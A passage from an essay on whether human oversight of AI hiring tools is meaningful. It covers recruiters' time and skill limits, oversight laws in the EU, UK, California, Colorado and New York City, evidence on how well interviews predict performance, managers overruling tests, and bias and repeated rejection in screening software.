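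Five practical conditions are easier to check for a recruiter: authority, information, competence, time and willingness. Authority gives her causal power, provided that the software lets her use it and her colleagues respect it. She needs both information and competence for epistemic access, because she learns little from an application if she doesn't know what to look for. Lack of time can undermine the other conditions. Willingness is roughly what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

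They deliberately leave competence out of their definition. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence largely overlaps with the conditions they already include. But they think someone without competence is unlikely to be effective. This supports the premise that oversight needs skill, although it is an argument from definitions, not a measurement.

The skill an overseer needs also depends on the risk. An analyst with the data and some knowledge of statistics can notice that a screening tool passes far fewer women than men, even if she has never read a résumé. But noticing that the tool rejects good account managers requires someone who knows what makes a good account manager. If recruiters lose skill, employers can still detect the gap between men and women but may miss the rejection of good candidates.

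### A recruiter who signs the shortlist

Suppose the recruiter at the software company receives an AI shortlist for the account manager job. The tool has rejected 255 of the 300 applicants and written a summary of each of the remaining 45. She reads the summaries, clicks "approve" and forwards the list to the head of sales. The company's records now show that a human made the decision.

She can remove any of the 45 applicants on the list, but if the software sends rejection emails as soon as it produces the list, she can do little for the other 255. If a button let her reinstate them after that, Sterz and colleagues would call it a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to make a difference. They don't demand complete control, and they think that for a tool that recommends university applicants, it might be enough if the overseer can disregard its output and report problems to the provider.

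She also can't tell from a summary what the model left out, and she knows nothing about the rejected applicants unless she opens their files. Relying on a summary is less risky for someone who attended the interview it describes. The specialist who called herself the deciding factor told Surati and colleagues that, thanks to AI summaries, "I don't have to do anything" more to process an interview. The specialist can at least compare the summary with what she remembers, but a hiring manager who missed the interview can't.

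A recruiter who has filled sales jobs for years may know exactly what to look for in a sales candidate. She may not know what to look for when hiring a database engineer, or if AI has written all her interview questions since she started.

If a recruiter has half an hour to review a list of 45 application summaries, she can spend 40 seconds on each. Reading the applications themselves at two minutes each would take an hour and a half, so the deadline prevents her from checking them all even if her manager allows it.

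Even a conscientious recruiter may have reasons not to look for mistakes. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who has to reduce unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable. Our recruiter has a more ordinary conflict, because her manager judges her by how quickly she fills jobs and every file she reopens delays the list. If the tool has worked well for months, she may also develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, recommends giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy, and she has neither when she spends all afternoon reading summaries in case one is wrong.

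An invented example shows why improving one condition may achieve little. Suppose a competent recruiter would have kept 20 of the 255 rejected applicants. The recruiter reviewing the rejections reads a random 26 of the applications, recognises a strong one 70% of the time, and can reinstate only half of the strong applicants she recognises because the others have already been sent rejection emails.

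| Change | Strong applicants she reinstates, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Training raises her recognition rate to 90% | 0.9 |
| The company delays the rejection emails | 1.4 |
| She reads all 255 applications | 7 |
| She reads all 255 and the company delays the emails | 14 |

Training, the remedy an employer is most likely to think of, helps least here. Reading everything helps most, but takes eight and a half hours and removes most of the reason for using the tool. The sample of 26 is still a worthwhile check on the tool, since finding even one strong applicant would be a reason to correct the criteria and rerun the screening.

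### What different laws require

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely. Since then, privacy rules that California approved in September 2025 have defined human involvement, and Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, has defined meaningful human review.

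These two laws and four others that matter for hiring differ in what triggers them and in what they require of the person. The last column shows how each law most likely applies to a rubric that AI drafts and people then use to score candidates.

| Law | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | Does it cover an AI-drafted rubric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision with significant effects that rests solely on automated processing | Intervene if the applicant asks | Probably not |
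| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the applicant asks | Probably not |
| California's privacy rules | A significant decision that software makes without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, which includes tools for recruitment and selection | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | Unclear |
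| New York City's Local Law 144 | A score or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion | Nothing specific | No |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Output that materially influences a hiring decision | Consider the original evidence and override the decision, if a rejected applicant asks for a review | Probably not |

### Human involvement as a way out

Under the first three laws in the table, an employer can avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person. Green points out that laws of this kind give organisations a reason to add superficial oversight. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. European data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the person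 responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder still to avoid Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally made the choice.

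A European employer that moved the agent's approved candidates on "almost blindly", as the senior recruiter does, would struggle to argue that a person had made the decision. The ruling concerned a score that one company sent to another, so applying it to an employer's own software would mean extending it. But applicants whom the agent rejects have a simpler case, because no person considers them.

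The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. To judge whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, employers must now consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling. The act also loosens the limits on solely automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, applicants must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and have a person intervene. The regulator's remark about rubber-stamping predates the act, but the act's wording follows the same idea.

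From January 2027, businesses covered by California's privacy rules can claim human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves 45 summaries without opening an application may not meet the second requirement.

Employers who want to avoid these rules have an incentive to say that AI merely informs their decisions. Green finds a contradiction in a similar claim by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing but upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green says, a score that can't alter any decision is not worth using. A hiring tool could still save reading time without altering any decision, but the employer would have to check its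 rejections to know whether it had altered any.

### Duties that apply even if a person decides

The AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Article 14 is mainly about how the maker designs the tool. In the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, the overseer must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time, but an employer might not read it that way. Sterz and colleagues note that little in the text directly addresses the overseer's intentions.

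These duties don't apply to recruiting tools yet. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Recruiting tools normally fall into this group. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus*, written before the amendments, gives the original date of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

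According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt from the act unless their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a screening tool in 2026 and still have no duty under the act to oversee it in 2028. But vendors often update their software, so there will probably be disputes about which changes are significant.

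Colorado's new law replaces a broader one from 2024 that was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It applies from January 2027 and drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Employers must tell applicants that they use AI. If they reject an applicant, they must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the AI played, and the applicant can then ask for a human review.

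The definition of that review requires the reviewer to have training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must also consider the relevant primary evidence available, so reading an AI summary of the résumé would presumably not be enough. Finally, she must not "default to the system output", which is hard to check because agreement alone doesn't prove carelessness.

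However, the employer doesn't have to provide this review before it rejects anyone, and has to offer it only as far as is "commercially reasonable". If all 255 rejected applicants for the account manager job lived in Colorado and one in ten asked for a review, 15 minutes each would come to about six and a half hours. The law doesn't specify whether that is reasonable. Applicants also have to know enough to ask. Green criticises such rights for making people seek help themselves after a decision has harmed them.

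New York City instead requires bias audits. An independent auditor must have tested a covered tool within the year before its use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh everything equally may not need an audit.

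### Why AI-drafted criteria mostly escape

Neither laws on automated decisions nor the usual bias tests cover a hiring rubric, because a rubric isn't a decision about any applicant. Drafting one doesn't require any applicant's data either.

Colorado's law comes a little closer, because it covers technology that processes personal data to produce information that can "guide" a decision about an individual. A lawyer might argue that this includes software that generates a rubric from a recorded call with the head of sales, since the recording contains her personal data and the rubric guides decisions about candidates. But the law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. That exemption makes sense for software that tidies up meeting notes, but it probably also covers software that adds a degree requirement nobody asked for.

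The law exempts systems that summarise or present information for human review, provided they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that lists an applicant's last three jobs should be exempt, but one that also calls him a strong fit for the role arguably goes beyond summarising.

The AI Act's treatment of drafting tools is less clear. A rubric generator sold as part of a recruiting system could count as a recruitment tool, but a general chatbot that a recruiter uses for the same purpose is a harder case. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes them as clarifying what the act currently covers, though they will not bind the courts.

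California's employment regulations may have the broadest scope. Since October 2025, they have covered automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them, which could include an AI-drafted rubric. They prohibit discrimination through such systems but do not require anyone to review the rubric. Under ordinary discrimination law, an unnecessary requirement that excludes far more people from one group than another may be unlawful whether a model or a manager wrote it. But a wrong criterion that affects all groups equally, such as knowledge of healthcare for a job that doesn't need it, breaks none of these laws, so only the employer has a reason to find it.

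### Blame without power

Requiring recruiters to oversee AI may leave them with the blame for its mistakes. Green argues that people can't reliably correct algorithms, but that their presence makes flawed ones seem safe to use. When an algorithm does harm, the leaders who chose it and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match by a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use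 the system.

Something similar could happen to the recruiter who approved the shortlist. Her manager chose the tool and gave her half an hour, but her name is on the approval. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, she is not morally responsible for rejections she couldn't see or reverse. Her manager may disagree, however, and Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

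Holding her responsible may not make her more careful either. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in human oversight, asked people about a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Overseers without a meaningful choice may reasonably conclude that paying attention makes no difference. The senior recruiter with the screening agent, however, inferred that she had control because she was responsible, so people at work may not always notice how little choice they have.

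The objection is weaker against the newer laws than against employers who merely name a reviewer, because these laws impose the duty on the organisation. A manager can still blame a recruiter in her annual review, however. The AI Act requires the employer to provide training, authority and support, so a recruiter who lacks them has evidence that her employer is at fault. In Colorado, the attorney general enforces the law against the businesses that make or use the tools. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the law also voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology, which makes it harder for vendors and employers to pass the cost to each other.

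More fundamentally, Green worries that people may fail at oversight even with all the power they need. He cites studies in which people typically overrode algorithms in the wrong cases, and in which explanations made them trust bad advice more. He therefore wants institutions to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then to submit the justification to public review. He would have them improve or abandon any algorithm too unreliable to use without constant corrections.

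He wrote about governments, and a private employer has no voters to consult, but it could still follow the first half of his proposal. Before buying a screening tool, the software company could run it on a past vacancy, give its recruiters the shortlist and the usual half hour to review it, and count how many known mistakes they correct. If they correct almost none, the company should not rely on their approval as a safeguard.

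### Records that make oversight checkable

An employer can't run that test on every vacancy, but it can keep records that show whether oversight is taking place. Colorado will require employers to keep records for at least three years that are reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. Its examples include version identifiers and changelogs for the software, but not what the reviewer read. For the account manager job, a more useful set would look like this:

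| Record | Example | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | The first draft of the rubric, with the prompt and the model's version | Whether the head of sales or the model added a criterion |
| What people read | The applications and transcripts the recruiter opened before approving the list | Whether she had any evidence beyond the summaries |
| What people changed | A deleted criterion, a new weight, two applicants added to the list, each with a short reason | Whether the review affected the outcome |
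| Who was rejected | A random sample of rejected applications, with a recruiter's own verdict on each | How often the tool rejects people she would have kept |

The first record is easy to keep because the software can save it automatically. It would have shown the recruitment director's team where item seven came from. The second is easy to misread because a recruiter can open a file without reading it. It can only prove that she didn't read the files she never opened.

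Counting how often a recruiter changes the algorithm's list can also mislead, unless we know how many changes the list needed. Green notes that some official guidance does not consider a person a real safeguard if they agree with the algorithm too often. But a recruiter with an excellent tool should rarely change anything, and if her employer expects her to overrule it in 10% of cases, she will do so whether or not those cases need it.

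A sample of rejected applications is the most valuable record. To keep the AI's decisions from influencing the recruiter, the employer could mix 20 rejected applications with ten that passed, hide the decisions, and ask her whom she would interview. If her choices differ from the tool's, a second recruiter should review those applications too, because the difference alone doesn't show which choice is right.

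A clean result from one vacancy is weaker evidence than it seems. If the recruiter reads 60 of the 255 rejected applications and finds nobody she would have kept, there could still be about ten such people among the 255, at the usual 95% confidence level. But if she reads 20 rejected applications for each of 15 similar vacancies and finds none in all 300, the share she would have kept is probably below 1%. This would take her 40 minutes per vacancy. The employer should restart the sampling whenever it changes the tool or starts hiring for a very different kind of job.

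These records contain applicants' personal data and show much of how recruiters spend their day. The employer needs to set a date for deleting them and tell recruiters what it logs. If it uses the logs mainly to discipline people, recruiters will learn to open every file for a few seconds so that it counts as reviewed. The results should instead go to someone who can change the criteria, the deadline or the tool. The recruiter should read the sample before the rejection emails go out, while the company can still invite any suitable applicants she finds.

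## Whether human judgement improves hiring decisions

Reading a sample of rejected applications helps only if recruiters judge them better than the tool did, or at least make different mistakes. Research gives reason to doubt that they judge them better. People who rely on their overall impression of a candidate predict job performance poorly, and some employers treat applicants worse because of their names. If recruiters' judgement adds little to hiring decisions, deskilling would do employers little harm.

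### How well interviews predict performance

Psychologists rate a selection method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and how well they later do the job. A coefficient of 0 means the scores predict no better than chance, and 1 means they rank candidates perfectly. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two random applicants for the same job will be the better worker with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the coefficient.

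*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best current estimates. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers, have an estimated validity of 0.42. The estimate is 0.19 for unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask what they like and form a general impression. The older estimates in the table are from a widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter.

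| Method | Older estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

If the head of sales interviews ten applicants and hires the highest scorer, the person she hires should be at about the 74th percentile of applicants on average with structured interviews, and at about the 61st with unstructured ones.

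The older estimates were higher because of a statistical correction. An earlier review had found a raw correlation of 0.28 between structured interview scores and job performance. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings raised this to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Range restriction occurs when people are hired for their high scores. Their scores are similar, so the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it is among all applicants. But in about 80% of validity studies, researchers tested existing employees who had been hired in some other way, so their scores were hardly restricted. Sackett and colleagues removed the range restriction correction and combined the result with a newer review to get 0.42. They leave out this correction whenever they can't estimate it properly, so their figures may be slightly too low.

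The validity of interviews also varies widely between workplaces. The estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) imply that structured interviews have a validity below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, and that unstructured interviews are no better than chance in a similar share of settings.

These results are evidence against the "gut instinct" that some recruiters now fall back on, but not for replacing people with AI, because people also conduct and score structured interviews. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues still had no comparable figures for AI-based assessments, and the later experiments with AI interviewers mostly measured whether candidates passed another interview or stayed in the job.

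### Managers who overruled a test

Managers might make better hires by sometimes overriding candidates' test scores. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined this at 15 companies that hired for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and software rated them green, yellow or red. HR managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

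The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays matter in these jobs because workers receive several weeks of paid training, and half of those whose departure the researchers could observe had left within 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test arrived. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was still available, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one was. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with 6% shorter stays, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they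 knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

Managers sometimes passed over an applicant for a lower-rated one, then hired the higher-rated applicant a month or more later. Green applicants whom managers had first passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red one did. The difference between green and yellow applicants was only 4%, which could be chance. Managers might have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, but data from the companies that recorded output per hour showed no sign of this.

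The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants had turned the job down. Their results held up when they looked only at vacancies with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. A bigger limitation is that the employees worked alone on one repetitive task. The HR managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

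The 25% gain in the study by Hoffman and colleagues came from a system in which managers could overrule the test, so the study doesn't show that they never should. But at locations where managers made exceptions one standard deviation more often than average, the gain was less than half as large. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work by Frankel in which, under some conditions, the best policy is to cap the number of exceptions. With a cap, a manager would save her exceptions for the candidates she feels surest about.

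### Bias in callbacks

Researchers can test employers for discrimination by sending fictitious applications that differ in the applicant's name and counting who gets a call. The largest such study, by Kline, Rose and Walters, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. It also cites Quillian and colleagues' 2017 review of field experiments, which found no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time.

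The 7% figure suggests that detectable bias is concentrated in a minority of positions, so an employer can't tell from a national average whether its own recruiters discriminate. Some of the companies probably screened applications with software, so the figure doesn't measure human bias alone.

Structuring interviews may make them fairer as well as more accurate. Sackett and colleagues compiled figures showing that White candidates outscored Black candidates by 0.32 standard deviations in unstructured interviews and 0.23 in structured ones. A difference in scores doesn't prove bias, but unstructured interviews also predict job performance less well, so employers have little reason to prefer them.

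Giving biased recruiters an algorithm's advice doesn't reliably correct their bias. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following hiring algorithms led employers to better or less conventional candidates. But they also cite a study by Bursell and Roumbanis in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone.

### Four million applications to one vendor's software

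Algorithms can discriminate without any advice from people. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities carried out the analysis of 4 million applications that IT Brew described. The applications came from 3.4 million people and went to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current staff in the role from random people in its own database. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average.

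Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, above the 80% threshold in US guidelines. But 10.6% of individual positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An employer that buys a screening tool should therefore ask for audit results for its own vacancies, because a vendor's overall figures can hide disparities in particular positions.

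The 10.6% pymetrics figure and the 7% from the callback study do not show that software is more biased than people. The callback study compared fictitious applicants whom the researchers had made equally appealing, while the pymetrics figure compares real applicants who may have differed in other ways.

The researchers also counted how often the software rejected someone, meaning it didn't recommend them, for every position they applied for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. That comparison is rough, but the researchers also found significantly more repeated rejection than they expected from each position's actual rejection rate.

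Part of the reason is that forty-two models served more than one employer and pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. A single poor performance could therefore affect every application the person made through pymetrics in that period.

Even by the software's own standards, the people it rejected everywhere they applied were suitable for some jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and each of the 939 applicants with results was recommended by at least 52. In a simulation of people applying more widely, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

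In the callback study, Bommasani and colleagues found that repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict. They suggest that excess repeated rejection may be distinctive of software from a single vendor. However, the fictitious applicants in that study were equally appealing by design, so employers had little reason to keep rejecting the same ones. Real applicants differ, and ten recruiters deciding independently might all reject the weakest. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done a job well. They also didn't see employers' final decisions. A games-based tool from 2022 may behave differently from a language model that reads résumés.

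### Why different mistakes can be useful

Even if one algorithm repeatedly rejects the same people, it may not leave more people without work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, sharing an algorithm changes who is left jobless but not how many.

It matters whether different employers wrongly reject the same applicants. Suppose five employers use a tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, always the same ones. All five employers then reject that 30%. If five recruiters each wrongly reject 40% of qualified applicants, but do so independently, only about 1% of qualified applicants are rejected by all five (0.4⁵), even though each recruiter is less accurate than the tool.

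Real recruiters' mistakes are less varied than this because recruiters share prejudices, and many now use the same few language models. The benefit of varied mistakes also goes mainly to applicants, so they and regulators have more reason to care about it than employers do. Each of the five employers would lose fewer qualified people with the tool, so none has a reason to pay for a recruiter just because her mistakes are different.

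### What a recruiter can know that a test does not

An employer does benefit when a recruiter knows something relevant that isn't in the applicant's file. For example, an applicant's résumé may say he managed "enterprise accounts", but the recruiter may know from placing three of his former colleagues that his team served small firms. She can write this fact down and someone else can verify it, unlike a gut feeling.

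Hoffman and colleagues expect such knowledge to be worth more in skilled and complex jobs. They cite one study in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and other measures lacked, and another in which managers' discretion over performance ratings was valuable in a skilled service profession. Neither study was about recruiters choosing candidates. Still, managing large customer accounts is more like the work in those studies than like data entry, so the result on overruling tests may not apply to hiring an account manager.

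A recruiter can also notice that the test measures the wrong thing. A model trained on current staff favours people who resemble them. If the software company's account managers avoid giving customers bad news, the model can't learn that the head of sales wants someone who will give it. With 300 employees, the company is also unlikely to have 50 account managers to train the model on. Much of the good evidence for tests comes from employers that fill the same job repeatedly.

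Sackett and colleagues found that the most valid methods tend to be those designed for a particular job, such as structured interviews and job knowledge tests. They recommend starting with a careful analysis of the job. To hire an account manager, for example, someone has to find out what the person will do all day and which mistakes would be serious, and then write questions based on the answers. The evidence for structured methods is therefore also evidence that skill in questioning a hiring manager is valuable. However, nobody appears to have measured how often recruiters notice that a criterion is wrong.

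### Reasons owed to candidates

Candidates can reasonably expect reasons as well as accuracy. Someone who has spent two evenings on an application and an interview has a fair claim to know why the company turned her down. A reason lets her correct a factual mistake, object to an improper criterion, or decide what to learn before she applies elsewhere. If software rejected her because of a score that nobody at the company can explain, she can't do any of these things, even if the software picks good employees. Colorado's new law gives some rejected applicants a right to an explanation, but candidates have a moral claim to one even where the law doesn't require it.

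Humans often give poor reasons for their decisions, although people sometimes use this argument to show that a human must make each one. An interviewer who disliked a candidate's accent can write "not the right fit", perhaps without realising what put him off. The candidate would learn more from a low score on a planned question about losing a large customer. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples and knowledge tests measure things people can improve with practice, so an employer can give rejected candidates useful advice.

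Employers therefore owe candidates criteria that someone at the company chose, understands and is willing to defend. An employer can meet this obligation without having a person read all 300 applications, but not if a model wrote the criteria and nobody knows why they are there.

### Rereading 800 rejected applications

The value of a recruiter's skill in screening depends on how many good applicants she recovers and how many poor ones she lets back in. In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI rejects 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those 800 are qualified. Rereading all 800 applications at one minute each takes 13.3 hours. A skilled recruiter recovers 14 of the 20 qualified applicants and wrongly reinstates 39 of the other 780. A less skilled recruiter recovers 8 and wrongly reinstates 78.

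| | Skilled recruiter | Less skilled recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recovered | 14 | 8 |
| Unqualified applicants reinstated | 39 | 78 |
| Reading time per qualified applicant recovered | 0.95 hours | 1.67 hours |
| The same, plus a 15-minute call to everyone reinstated | 1.9 hours | 4.4 hours |

Both recruiters spend the same time reading, but the less skilled one recovers fewer qualified applicants and reinstates twice as many unqualified ones. Including the time spent calling everyone who was reinstated, each qualified applicant she recovers takes more than twice as much time as one recovered by the more skilled recruiter.

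The skilled recruiter's figures may be optimistic. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters without AI judged 72% of applications correctly. If a recruiter were that accurate with both groups, she would recover about 14 of the 20 qualified applicants but also reinstate about 218 of the 780 unqualified ones. When nearly everyone in a pile is unqualified, even a modest error rate leaves the qualified applicants far outnumbered among those reinstated.

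The recruiter can use her skill more efficiently by focusing on applicants just below the cut-off. If 15 of the 20 qualified applicants are among the 200 closest to it, she can read those 200 in 3.3 hours and recover ten or eleven qualified applicants, or one about every 19 minutes. She should also read a random sample from further down, because the tool may rank a strong applicant with an unusual career at the very bottom.

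Recruiters shortlist some low-ranked applicants when there are few enough applicants to read. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. These percentages don't measure how good those applicants were.

Whether recovering the 14 applicants is worth the time depends on the other 200. If those 200 already include plenty of strong candidates for ten interview slots, the employer gains little from finding more, although the 14 gain a fair chance. If the job is hard to fill, the 13 hours could be well spent.

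### Where people add most

The evidence supports different uses of human judgement at different stages of hiring:

| Stage | Where human judgement helps | Where structure or AI does better |
|---|---|---|
| Job design | Finding out what the job requires and removing wrong criteria | Turning agreed criteria into a consistent rubric |
| Sourcing | Possibly knowing where unusual candidates work, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal | Searching large databases quickly |
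| Screening | Checking samples of rejected applicants and adding facts missing from the file | Applying a tested criterion to hundreds of people |
| Interviewing | Asking planned questions, following up and scoring the answers | Keeping to the plan; AI interviewers have done well in high-volume hiring |
| Offer | Making a few exceptions for stated reasons | Combining scores, at least for simple jobs |

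The strongest evidence favors structured interviews over unstructured ones. The evidence on the offer stage is good but comes from simple jobs, and the evidence on job design is indirect. No study has compared how well skilled recruiters and current generative AI find applicants who were wrongly rejected.

The third premise is therefore true of only some kinds of oversight. Recruiters can probably improve hiring by questioning the criteria and checking a sample of rejected applications, but they may make it worse if they overrule scores whenever a candidate feels wrong, even though doing so gives them more control. The skills worth protecting are only part of recruiters' general judgement.

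Large employers can check whether their own recruiters' judgement improves hiring. Hoffman and colleagues point out that their method needs only data that many companies already hold: applicants' scores, who hired whom, and how long each person stayed. An employer could also record the reason for each exception and see which reasons tend to precede good hires. The software company makes too few hires a year to learn much this way, so it would have to rely largely on bigger employers' findings.
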